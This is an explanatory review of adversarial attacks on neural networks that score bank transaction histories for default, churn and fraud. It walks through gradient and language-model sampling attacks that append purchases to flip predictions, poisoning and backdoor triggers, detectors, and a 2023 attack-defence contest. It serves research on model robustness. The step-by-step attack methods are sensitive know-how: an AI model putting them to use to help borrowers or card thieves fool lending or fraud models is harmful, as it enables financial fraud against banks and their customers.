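# Adversarial attacks on neural networks that model financial event sequences

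## How banks use models of transaction histories, and how such models can be attacked

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make it err, either by altering the input to a trained model or by tampering with the training. Such attacks concern banks because they use neural networks to estimate, from customers' transaction histories, who will default on a loan, who will leave the bank and which payments are fraudulent. A transaction history is a kind of event sequence, a time-ordered list of a customer's events. Customers add to their own histories every time they pay for something, so they produce some of the data that the bank uses to assess them.

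Research on adversarial attacks began outside finance, when researchers in 2004 found inputs that fooled the simple linear models in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute such inputs for neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) published the first study devoted to attacks on models of transaction histories, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, which showed that a few added purchases can change a model's decision.

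### What a record holds

Each record in a transaction history describes one payment. In the histories published with *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023), a record consists of a merchant category code, an amount, a currency and a time. The merchant category code is a standard number for the type of business that took the payment, such as a pharmacy, a grocer or a cash machine. The international standard ISO 18245 defines the codes (Visa's *TransactionGPT*, 2025), and about 1,000 categories occur in the 2023 data. In words, a short history might be: grocer, 23 euros, Monday evening; cash machine, 100 euros, Tuesday morning; pharmacy, 8 euros, Tuesday noon.

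A payment company receives records from millions of cards mixed together in the order of payment. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes another Visa model. The researchers group the records by card, sort them by time, and separate the attributes that stay the same for a card (such as the issuing bank and card type) from those that change with every payment (such as the merchant and amount). The model takes in five fixed attributes and sixteen changing ones, whose names the researchers do not disclose.

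Some histories include more than payments. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained *PRAGMA*, a model for the online bank Revolut, on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The data include customers' movements through the bank's app, their trades and the bank's messages to them, along with profile details such as account plan and region.

### From a history to a probability

A neural network works on numbers, so the first step is to convert each record into numbers. Zaytsev and colleagues sort amounts into 100 bins with the same number of payments in each, and split the time into hour, day, weekday and month, so that every field becomes a category. The network represents each category by a list of numbers called an embedding, stored as a row in a table. Training sets these numbers, and categories that play similar parts in customers' behaviour tend to get similar embeddings.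 When Yeh and colleagues plotted a sample of merchant embeddings in two dimensions, drug stores lay close to grocery stores, while wholesale clubs and clothing shops formed clusters further away.

The network joins the embeddings of a record's fields into one vector, so a history of 300 payments becomes a series of 300 vectors. An encoder then condenses the series into a single vector. A recurrent network does this by going through the payments in order and updating a running summary after each; its common forms are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). A convolutional network slides small filters along the series and picks up short patterns wherever they occur. A transformer weighs each payment against others in the history, however far apart they lie. A last layer turns the encoder's output into a probability. For a simple recurrent network the calculation fits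 in two lines:

h_t = GRU(h_{t−1}, e_t)

p = σ(w · h_T + b)

Here e_t is the vector of the t-th payment, h_t is the running summary after that payment, T is the number of payments, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability of default. The last payment enters the final summary directly, while information about an earlier payment has passed through every update since.

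The attack studies of 2021 and 2023 used recurrent and convolutional networks, but the designs that payment companies now publish are mostly transformers. Yeh and colleagues compared a transformer with recurrent networks on Visa's in-house measure of how well a model spots abnormal behaviour. Their transformer scored 2.12 times as high as the system then in operation. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the figure to 1.44, and replacing it with a GRU lowered it to 1.40. The Brazilian online bank Nubank chose a transformer partly because spending varies with the seasons, so payments many months apart can be related (*Your Spending Needs Attention*, 2025). An attack that succeeds on a small GRU therefore does not necessarily work on the models that banks build today.

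Developers now first train one large network on unlabelled histories, because only part of a bank's data has labels such as "this customer defaulted". They then use labelled examples to adapt the network to a particular task. For the first stage, Ostroukhov and colleagues hide parts of the records and train the network to fill them in. Yeh and colleagues train theirs to predict the next payment, and its first guess at the merchant category is right 43% of the time. Ostroukhov and colleagues use one pretrained network for six tasks and update only 2 to 4% of its parameters for each, so a flaw in the shared parameters could affect several decisions at once.

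### The decisions that rest on the score

Research on attacks often studies models that predict credit default, churn or fraud. A default model uses a customer's history up to the day of the assessment to estimate the chance that the customer will fail to repay. Ostroukhov and colleagues predict default within the first 12 months. A churn model estimates the chance that the customer will leave the bank. Fraud models often score single payments as they happen. In the payment-risk model *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), each payment triggers a lookup of the earlier history and one pass through the network, and a decision system acts on the score. Visa runs a model that helps to approve or decline payments when the bank that issued the card is unavailable.

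Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, their survey of attacks on financial AI, that such scores often trigger the next step, like blocking a payment or approving a loan, with little opportunity for a person to intervene. A wrong score then leads to a wrong action within moments, and its effects can enter the data the bank later uses to retrain its models.

The attacker's position depends on which decision the bank is using the model to make. A borrower who wants to look reliable controls the account and can spend months on the deception. A thief with a stolen card adds payments to someone else's history and needs each one to look like the victim's own.

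### ROC AUC

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure of a model that predicts defaults, because defaults are rare. Only 4% of the customers in Zaytsev and colleagues' data defaulted, so a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right 96% of the time without identifying a single defaulter. Researchers mostly use ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case (here a defaulter) above a randomly chosen negative one (a payer). A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

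An invented example with five customers shows the arithmetic. The scores are the model's estimates of the risk of default.

| Customer | What happened | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | defaulted | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | defaulted | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| C | repaid | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | repaid | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E | repaid | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two defaulters (A and B) and three payers (C, D and E) make six defaulter-payer pairs. Before the attack, A ranks above all three payers and B ranks above D and E, so 5 of the 6 pairs are in the right order and ROC AUC is 0.83. The defaulters then add purchases that lower A's score to 0.2 and B's to 0.05. Only one pair is still in the right order (A above E), so ROC AUC falls to 1/6, or 0.17, which is worse than random guessing. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, it turns away A and C before the attack, one defaulter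 and one payer. After the attack, it lends to both defaulters and refuses only C, who would have repaid.

Real models start with a lower ROC AUC than the one in this example. Zaytsev and colleagues describe 0.7 as typical for predicting default, so an attack that lowers it by 0.2 leaves the model no better than chance.

ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks a whole group of borrowers, but an individual attacker needs only to get under the bank's threshold, which can happen while the group's ROC AUC hardly changes. ROC AUC can also hide large differences in how well models find rare cases. Ostroukhov and colleagues report that their largest model beat a purpose-built credit model by 12% in ROC AUC and by 130% in the area under the precision–recall curve, which focuses on how accurately a model picks out the few defaulters.

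### Types of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. The attacker starts from a real input x and looks for a similar input x′, called an adversarial example, that the model gets wrong. If f(x) is a borrower's risk score, the attacker tries to make f(x′) as low as possible while keeping the difference between x and x′ within a limit, such as a few added payments.

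In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or altering training data, or by tampering with the model's parameters or training code. When a bank trains on its own customers' histories, every account holder contributes a little of the training data. An outsider can normally choose only the purchases, though, and the bank supplies the label (repaid or defaulted). NIST calls poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

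An attacker who controls the labels can do damage much more easily. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment by Kure and colleagues (2025) on insurance claims, in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%. Somebody would need access to the insurer's records to do this. An attacker can also work more slowly, over repeated retraining. In an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2024), also cited by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker added a few bad examples in each round of training. The error rate was only 0.73% after ten rounds but reached 30% by the fifteenth. Zhan and colleagues used artificial points on a plane, which are very different from bank data, but their experiment shows how a bank's overall accuracy could look normal for many rounds during such an attack.

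A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains a model to give to a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on every input that lacks the trigger, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor. In a model that predicts whether customers will default, the trigger might be a particular short sequence of purchases, and the model would predict "will repay" for any history ending with it. The attacker must control training data to plant the response and input data to insert the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attacks in the literature require control over both.

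The NIST taxonomy also covers attacks that extract private information from a model and attacks that degrade or disrupt its service for everyone. Neither kind is meant to change the decision about a particular customer.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the training data, architecture and parameters of the model under attack, called the target model. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how a slight change in the input would change the score. Few outsiders could get this information from a bank, so researchers study the white-box case mainly to test a model against the strongest possible attacker.

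In the black-box case, the attacker does not have the model but may be able to send it inputs and observe the score, or at least the final decision. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online image service but a very large one for a lender, since nobody can file several hundred loan applications unnoticed.

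An attacker who can make only a few queries to the target model can use a substitute model instead. The attacker trains or obtains a model that does a similar job, builds the attack using full access to that model, and then uses the result against the target. Such attacks often transfer, meaning they also work on the target, because models that learn the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Research summarised by Vassilev and colleagues found that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

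Studies of attacks on transaction models use "black-box" for any attacker who lacks the target model, whatever data the attacker has. Fursov and colleagues, for example, use it for an attack in which they trained the attacker's substitute model on 35% of a data set and the target on the other 65%. This attacker would belong in NIST's intermediate class, gray-box, which covers attackers who hold data distributed like the target's training data. An outsider without thousands of real customer histories might do considerably worse than the published figures, so it is useful to check what data the attacker had in each study.

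Real attackers may not use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had been uncertain about. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### What separates transactions from images and text

Many methods for building adversarial examples come from work on images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly without a person noticing. These conditions mostly don't hold for transaction histories.

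The bank keeps the transaction records, so a customer cannot delete last month's payments or insert a new one between them. Fursov and colleagues conclude that an attacker can in most cases only append new events to the end of the history, whereas someone trying to fool a text classifier can reword any sentence. Appended events still reach the model when developers shorten long histories. Ostroukhov and colleagues, for example, keep only the most recent events of customers who have more than 6,500, so a new purchase is always included.

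Every appended event also costs money, and Fursov and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to spend as little as possible. The natural measures of an attack's size are therefore the number of added payments and their total value. Some attacks cost less than that total because they include purchases the customer would have made anyway.

Merchant categories are discrete, with nothing halfway between a pharmacy and a grocer. Following a gradient through the embedding space therefore usually leads to a point that matches no category. The attacker has to take the nearest real category, or try several and keep whichever lowers the score most. Vassilev and colleagues report the same difficulty in network security, where methods developed for continuous data, applied without adaptation, produced examples that could not occur in practice.

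Neighbouring records in a transaction history are only loosely connected. A word that does not belong stands out in a sentence, but a pharmacy purchase after a cash withdrawal looks normal. There is also no settled way to judge whether two histories mean the same thing, while for two sentences there more or less is.

Hardly anyone looks at individual transaction records. Visa alone processes more than 300 billion transactions a year, roughly 9,500 a second. A payment added by an attacker therefore has to pass automated checks, and Zaytsev and colleagues point out that banks often have models that detect and ignore fake transactions.

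Customers can influence some of a model's inputs far more easily than others. They can make new purchases, for example, but can't change the date they first topped up an account. Ostroukhov and colleagues found that adding the customer's profile to the smallest version of their model raised its recall on fraud (the share of frauds it catches) by 86% relative to a version that used events alone. The comparison didn't involve an attacker, but it suggests that purchases alone would influence a model that includes the profile less than they would influence one that takes in nothing else.

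A model that is stable in normal operation may not resist attack. When Ostroukhov and colleagues removed the latest events from each history to imitate delays in the bank's data feed, fraud precision and recall fell by no more than 0.2%. But they removed events because they were recent, whereas an attacker picks events for their effect on the score.

### Basic defences

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data so the model learns to classify them properly. It takes a lot of computing, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

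A bank can detect suspicious inputs with a separate model that tells altered histories from genuine ones or, before the main model computes its score, filters out individual payments that look planted. Detection has worked poorly in other fields. For example, Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Banks may be better placed than image services because an attacker can only add plausible purchases to the end of a history.

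Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Its input is usually summary figures instead of the raw transaction sequence. Zaytsev and colleagues gave their model about 400, mostly sums and averages of spending within a single merchant category. One more payment in a category the customer uses often barely changes such a figure, but a first payment in a new category can change it a lot. A tree's output changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but trying candidate purchases one after another still works.

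Any defence can look strong against an attacker who does not know about it. Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of 13 published defences and got past all of them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers to test every new defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

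## The 2021 study: a few added purchases change a model's decision

Fursov and colleagues tested whether a customer could change a neural network's predictions about them just by making more purchases. The team came from Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, and the AI laboratory of Sber, Russia's largest bank. They trained their own networks on customer records from three financial institutions and attacked those networks rather than a working bank.

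### Four data sets, split between defender and attacker

In two of the four data sets, Age 1 (29,973 customers) and Age 2 (6,886), the network sorts customers into four age groups. Few people would pay to change a bank's estimate of their age, so these sets mainly show how easily an attack can change a prediction. The other two sets involve decisions with money at stake. In the churn set (5,000 customers), the network predicts whether a customer will leave the bank, and in the credit-scoring set (332,216), whether a borrower will default on a consumer loan.

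The networks were small, with a single layer of 256 units in the GRU and the LSTM and 64 filters in the convolutional network. The input for each event was a merchant category code and an amount. The GRU, the target model in the main experiments, predicted the right label for 56% of test customers on Age 1, 66% on Age 2, 67% on churn and 86% on credit scoring.

The attacker's substitute GRU was trained on 35% of the data and the target on 65%, but the substitute still came within three percentage points of the target's accuracy on every task. For credit scoring, that 35% was roughly 100,000 borrowers with known outcomes.

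The published figures for the credit set are inconsistent. Fursov and colleagues list 3,117,026 transactions for 332,216 clients, or about nine each, but give a mean history length of 268. This affects how to interpret the main result, because the attack on that set appends six events, equal to about 2% of a history of 268 but nearly two-thirds of a history of nine.

### A gradient step, then the nearest real code

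The gradient attacks adapt the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for images in 2014. The attacker needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network becomes less sure of the correct label. If p is the probability the network gives that label, the usual choice is L = −log p. The attacker picks one event, takes its embedding e, and computes the gradient ∇L, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each coordinate of e. Then the attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

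e′ = e + ε · sign(∇L)

The sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1 or −1. Since e′ rarely matches a real merchant category, the attacker puts the nearest real code in the event. In the black-box setting, the attacker gets the gradient from the substitute model.

An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the steps. The attacker has appended an event with code A, which sits at (0, 0), and the gradient there is (0.3, −0.2). With a step of ε = 0.8, the new point is

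e′ = (0, 0) + 0.8 · (1, −1) = (0.8, −0.8).

The other two codes are B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). The distance from e′ is √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.82 to B, √(0.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 1.97 to C, and 1.13 to A. B is nearest, so the attacker replaces A with B.

The gradient can also be used to estimate the change in the loss. Moving from A to B changes the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0, so the loss should rise by about 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Suppose the network had given the correct label a probability of 0.6, which is a loss of 0.51. Raising the loss to 0.81 would lower that probability to 0.44, which flips the prediction in a two-class task with a threshold of one half. Choosing C would have lowered the loss by about 0.2 and made the network more confident in the correct label.

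Moving from e′ to the real code B reduces the forecast rise from 0.4 to 0.3. If the step is too small, the event doesn't change. With ε = 0.3, for example, the new point (0.3, −0.3) is still closer to A than to B. Fursov and colleagues set ε to 1.0 and ran 30 steps. To change several events, they worked greedily, one event at a time.

This procedure doesn't check whether a purchase looks normal, so the team added a variant that rejects codes to which a language model of transactions assigns too low a probability in their context. The variant performed about as well as the plain version on all four data sets.

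### Sampling from a language model of transactions

Fursov and colleagues' Sampling Fool attack uses a masked language model instead of gradients. Like Revolut's network, this model is trained to fill in hidden parts of real histories. Given a history with a gap, it returns a probability for every merchant category that could fill the gap, and these probabilities reflect which purchases tend to occur together.

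The attacker hides some events at random, draws replacements according to these probabilities, and repeats this to produce 200 complete candidate histories. The substitute model scores each one, and the attacker keeps the candidate that does the most damage. This is a random search among plausible histories. The attack's gains levelled off at about 100 candidates.

A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how adventurous the draws are. If the language model gives code i the score s_i, the probability of drawing that code is

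q_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ).

With τ = 1, the attacker samples from the model's own probabilities. Suppose these are 0.6 for a grocer, 0.3 for a pharmacy and 0.1 for a jeweller. At τ = 2, the value that Fursov and colleagues used, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The jeweller is then sampled almost twice as often, so the attacker has more varied candidates to search, but the average candidate is less typical.

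### Replacing events and appending them

Both attacks have a version that replaces events anywhere in the history. Customers can only add new events, so the researchers also built versions that append a fixed number of events to the end and optimise only those. The gradient attack appended four events and the sampling attack appended two, except on credit scoring, where both appended six.

The attacker can choose the appended events together or one at a time. In the sequential sampling attack, the attacker repeatedly adds whichever event most reduces the probability of the correct label, given the events already added. This takes more computation than choosing them together, but it changed more predictions on all three data sets where the team tried it.

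The number of events changed by the replacement attacks varied by customer. Sampling Fool replaced about 13 events per history on Age 1 and 15 on churn. The gradient version replaced fewer than two on Age 1 and between eight and nine on churn and credit scoring. Replacing events therefore often took more changes than appending them.

### What "adversarial accuracy" measures

The study's main measure is adversarial accuracy. In words, Fursov and colleagues describe it as the share of examples that the target classifies correctly after the attack. Their formula defines something else:

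AA = (1/N) · Σ 1{C(x_i) = C(x̃_i)}

Here x_i is a customer's original history, x̃_i is the attacked version, C gives the target model's predicted label, and 1{…} equals 1 when the predicted labels for the two histories match and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the true label, so AA is the share of predictions that the attack left unchanged, whether they were right or wrong.

The researchers also report a normalised accuracy drop, which scores each changed prediction as one divided by the number of altered events. For an attack that always appends k events, it should equal (1 − AA)/k, and the published numbers follow this formula. On Age 1, the gradient attack appended four events and left 0.47 of predictions unchanged, and (1 − 0.47)/4 rounds to 0.13, the reported figure.

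Before the attack, the target model classified 56% of Age 1 customers correctly. Reading 0.47 as accuracy would therefore suggest a loss of nine percentage points, when in fact more than half of all predictions had changed. Some of these changes may have accidentally corrected the model's earlier mistakes.

Another problem is that the credit-scoring figure pools two kinds of attack, so it does not show how many defaulters would have obtained a loan. The researchers pushed the model's prediction for each test customer away from the correct label. This means making a borrower who will default look reliable, which is what a fraudster wants, but also making a borrower who will repay look like a defaulter, which hardly any customer would pay for.

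### How many predictions changed

The table shows the share of predictions that stay unchanged under attacks that only append events, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. The target and substitute models are both GRUs, and each figure comes from 1,000 test histories.

| Task | Events appended (gradient / sampling) | Gradient, black-box | Sampling, black-box | Gradient, white-box | Sampling, white-box |
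|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 4 / 2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Age 2 | 4 / 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Churn | 4 / 2 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Credit scoring | 6 / 6 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

On credit scoring, six appended purchases changed 56% of the predictions when the attacker had only a substitute model, and 86% when the attacker had the target model itself. The gradient attack that replaced events changed only a third of the credit predictions in the black-box setting, with more than eight replacements per history. Restricting the attacker to appending purchases did not weaken the attack.

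Access to the target helped the gradient attack far more than the sampling attack. With sampling, the attacker's model only ranks candidates that the language model has already drawn. On credit scoring, the sampling attack did slightly worse in the white-box setting, leaving 80% of predictions unchanged, compared with 73% in the black-box setting. Better information should not hurt an attacker, so the difference is presumably due to chance in the search.

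Fursov and colleagues claim that changing two events on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8, which overstates their results. Their main black-box table covers 23 combinations of attack and data set, and the attack changed at least 80% of predictions in only three of them, all on Age 2. Of those three, only the sequential sampling attack altered as few as two events. It is reported to have changed 88% of predictions, but that figure is doubtful because the normalised accuracy drop reported beside it implies 78%. On the other data sets, no attack in that table changed more than 56%. In a separate black-box test against a convolutional model, the sampling attack changed 91% of predictions on Age 1 by appending two events.

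Age 2 also seems to be an unusually easy target. The gradient attack changed 81% of predictions there while lowering the network's confidence by only 0.07 on average. A shift that small can flip a label only if the network was already nearly undecided. On credit scoring, the same attack changed 56% of predictions and lowered confidence by 0.22 on average. The researchers note that attacks work best on borderline cases, which in lending are the applicants near the approval threshold.

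On the churn set, attacks also changed the model's prediction less often for customers with long histories, and the successful ones needed more altered events. Predictions for new customers with few transactions, about whom a lender knows least, would therefore be the easiest to manipulate.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong architecture

An outsider may not know what kind of network the bank uses, so the team tested a convolutional substitute against an LSTM target and a GRU substitute against a convolutional target. The table shows the share of predictions that the appended gradient attack left unchanged, alongside results for a substitute and target of the same type.

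| Task | GRU substitute, GRU target | Convolutional substitute, LSTM target | GRU substitute, convolutional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Age 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | not reported |
| Churn | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Credit scoring | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks become much less effective when the architectures differ. The results clearly support this for Age 2, where the attack on the LSTM nearly stopped working, and for this attack on credit scoring. On Age 1, however, the mismatched attacks did better than the matched one, and on churn the difference was small. Moving from the GRU pair to the LSTM target also changes both whether the architectures match and which model is attacked, so an LSTM that happened to be easier or harder to fool would give the same pattern as good or bad transfer.

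The researchers suggest that appended events work well because recurrent networks give the most weight to the end of a history, while convolutional networks do not. The results for the convolutional target don't fit this explanation well. On Age 1, four appended events changed 98% of its predictions, more than for either recurrent target. A filter that reacts strongly to a particular purchase will react wherever that purchase appears, including at the end, so a convolutional network may be vulnerable to appended events without giving recent events extra weight.

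None of the attacked models was a transformer, so a bank that uses one cannot tell from these results how vulnerable its model is and would have to test the attacks on that model.

### What the added purchases cost and how they look

The attack would be impractical if it needed expensive purchases. Fursov and colleagues tested this on Age 1 by using the gradient attack to append a single event with a limited amount. The attack changed 91% of predictions at a limit of 300 currency units, 88% at 500, 80% at 1,000, and between 95% and 99% at limits from 3,000 to 100,000. They interpreted this as showing that the attack's success does not depend on the amount. Larger limits did have a slight advantage, but small purchases were still almost as effective. In these networks, the kind of merchant evidently mattered much more than the amount.

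The researchers do not state whether this attacker had access to the target model or only to a substitute, but the figures appear to come from a white-box attack. In the black-box test on the same data set, four appended events changed only 53% of predictions, so it would be odd for a single event to change 91% under the same conditions. The finding that cheap purchases suffice is therefore safest to read as applying to an attacker who knows the model.

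The team computed three measures on Age 1 to judge whether the added events looked realistic. The diversity rate is the number of different codes the attack used, divided by the number available. The repetition rate is the share of added codes that the customer had already used. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a history. If the model assigns probability P to a history of n events, perplexity is P^(−1/n), so a model that gave every event a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

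| Source of the added events | Diversity | Repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes, all equally likely | 0.99 | 0.47 | 7.49 |
| Random codes, by how common they are | 0.37 | 0.99 | 3.02 |
| Sampling, replacing | 0.62 | 0.80 | 4.28 |
| Sampling, appending | 0.77 | 0.58 | 6.01 |
| Gradient, replacing | 0.15 | 0.57 | 4.71 |
| Gradient, appending | 0.08 | 0.11 | 17.76 |

The appended gradient attack repeatedly used about 15 of the 187 codes, and nearly nine in ten of its purchases were of a kind the customer had never made. Its histories scored as less plausible under the language model than histories extended with random codes. The sampling attack's histories were more plausible, though those from its appended version scored closer to randomly extended histories than to real ones. The amounts were weaker evidence of an attack than the codes, since those in the sampling attack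 followed much the same distribution as real amounts.

### The defences the team tried

Fursov and colleagues first tried adversarial training. On the Age 2 data set, averaged over ten runs, about 15,000 adversarial examples, or more than two per customer, were enough to make the network resist most of the attacks. The sampling attack still worked, though less well. The test also favoured the defender, because it used the same kind of attack the network had just trained on.

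The other defence was a separate GRU that classified histories as attacked or genuine. Half of its test examples were genuine, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Churn | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, replacing | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Sampling, appending | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, replacing | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
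| Gradient, appending | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The detector caught the appended gradient attack almost every time. It did, at best, little better than guessing against replacements sampled from the language model. When the same sampling method could only append, the detector's accuracy was 0.97 or more. A customer has no means of carrying out the replacement attack that the detector missed, and the researchers conclude that a bank can detect the realistic attacks in most cases.

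A detector with an accuracy of 0.99 could still be hard to use. Suppose a bank screens a million histories, of which 100 are manipulated, and the detector misclassifies 1% of both the genuine and the manipulated ones. It would catch about 99 attackers and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real. The false alarm rate matters more here than overall accuracy, but the study reports only overall accuracy.

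The attackers in this test also did not try to evade the detector. An attacker who trains their own detector can search for events that fool both networks at once. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) built such attacks for six public time-series data sets, none of which contained transactions. Their attacks balanced damage and concealment better than standard attacks did.

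### Two earlier papers from the same group

Both families of attack go back to a March 2020 paper by Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*. Their method compressed a history into one vector, altered the vector and decoded it into a new history. One version changed the vector at random, favouring steps that changed the predicted label with few edits. The other followed a gradient, minimising the substitute model's score for the correct label plus a penalty for distance from the original. The researchers tested both on predicting a customer's gender from three days of card transactions, about ten events on average. The random version lowered the target model's ROC AUC by 0.64, but its edits amounted to 72% of the history's length. The gradient version lowered it by 0.36 with edits of 20%. HotFlip,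 an existing attack on text classifiers that swaps single tokens, lowered it by 0.24 with edits of 10%. The team noted that a bank customer can only add transactions, but it tested the addition-only version on news headlines, where it did equal damage with more edits.

Sampling Fool first appeared in June 2020, when Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, proposed it as a simple baseline for a more elaborate attack called DILMA. DILMA adjusts the language model itself for every history it attacks, by minimising

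L = β · (1 − D(x, x′))² − log(1 − C(x′)).

D is a network's estimate of the number of edits between the original x and the altered x′, C is the substitute's probability for the correct label, and β sets the balance between them. The loss is lowest when a single edit drives C towards zero. The tests used two open sets of bank transactions, labelled by age and gender. After adversarial training on 5,000 examples, HotFlip's normalised accuracy drop on the gender set fell from 0.97 to 0.10, while Sampling Fool's fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 and that of DILMA with sampling from 0.83 to 0.82. A detector separated HotFlip's output from real histories with a ROC AUC of 0.99 and Sampling Fool's with 0.69. The researchers describe the detector's scores against their own methods as only slightly better than guessing, but this understates its scores against DILMA with sampling, which were 0.57 on the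 age set and 0.83 on the gender set. Their attacks could edit events anywhere, and the substitute had seen half of the target's training data. The 2021 detection results suggest that much of the advantage disappears when the attacker can only append.

### Attacks on models of event timing

Some networks predict when the next event will happen, and an attacker can fool these by shifting the times of events. Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process*, attacked two recurrent networks of this kind. Such a model estimates an intensity, the rate at which events are expected at each moment given the past. In a Hawkes process, the best-known example, every event makes further events more likely for a while:

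λ(t) = μ + Σ α · exp(−β · (t − t_i))

The sum runs over all past event times t_i, μ is the background rate, α is the jump after each event and β is the speed at which the jump fades. The researchers simulated 100,000 event times from each of three processes and moved them slightly along the gradient. Repeating small gradient steps did the most damage when the attacker had the target model. When they built the attack on a larger network and transferred it, single-step attacks worked better than repeated ones. They also tried a simpler attack that needs no model. It deletes the earliest event and inserts one at a random time, as someone might do by filing a false crime report. An attack that chose the inserted time by gradient also shifted the fitted process. Against the more flexible of the two networks, α/β was 1.09 for the attacked events and 0.96 for the originals. This ratio is the average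 number of further events that one event sets off, and when it is above 1, activity grows without limit. Khorshidi's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms to Improve Robustness*, treats this shift as a risk for anyone who fits such formulas to data. The experiments used no bank records.

A later attack on timing models changes the order of events as well as their times. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, trained a network to reorder a sequence and then adjust the times to match the new order. They tested the attack on a transformer that, on shopping data from the online marketplace Taobao, predicted the type of the next event correctly 44% of the time. The attack cut this to 9% when it used the target model itself (the white-box case) and to 16% when it used a substitute, even though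 the substitute had learned from the same training data and differed only in its random starting point. Adversarial training against a standard gradient attack raised accuracy under attack to 42% in the substitute case but only to 19% in the white-box case. Someone who controls a bank's data feed could reorder payments this way, and so could a merchant, within limits, by choosing when to submit charges.

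### Reuse without independent replication

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2021 experiments on transaction data. Researchers connected to the 2021 team reused the attacks in a 2023 contest over a credit default model, but that was a new experiment with different data and rules.

In their 2026 survey, Zeng and colleagues repeat the headline figure, reporting that altering one or two records gives success rates above 0.8 in black-box settings. They do not mention that most of the black-box tests fell well short of that. They write that there is still no effective way to detect the attack or defend against it, although Fursov and colleagues tested both a detector and adversarial training. They also credit the 2021 paper with an attack on Google's stock price that it does not contain.

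## The competition between attackers and defenders of a credit default model

In early 2023, 58 contestants tried to break a neural network that predicts loan defaults, and 42 tried to build a model that would withstand such attacks. Alexey Zaytsev, who worked on the 2021 study, and his colleagues ran the contest and analysed it in a 2023 paper, revised in 2024. In the 2021 study, one team had designed both the attacks and the defences. The contest's attackers and defenders competed against each other for prize money, so attackers had a reason to look for weaknesses that the defenders had missed.

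### The rules of the contest

The organisers used a year of anonymised transactions. Every customer had at least 300, and the model took in the last 300. The label "default" marks an account at least 90 days overdue, according to *Contest legeng*, the Data Fusion Contest's rules page. Defaulters make up 4% of customers, a higher share than in the original data, because the organisers selected customers to make the two classes less unequal.

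The organisers trained the target model, a GRU, on the records of 50,000 customers, which they did not release. They gave contestants the trained model and 7,080 labelled histories. Attackers also received 4,200 unlabelled histories to alter.

An attacker could change at most ten of a customer's transactions, about 3% of the model's input. The attacker could alter only the merchant category code and the amount, not the time or currency, and could not add or delete transactions. Each new amount had to fall within a set range for its merchant type.

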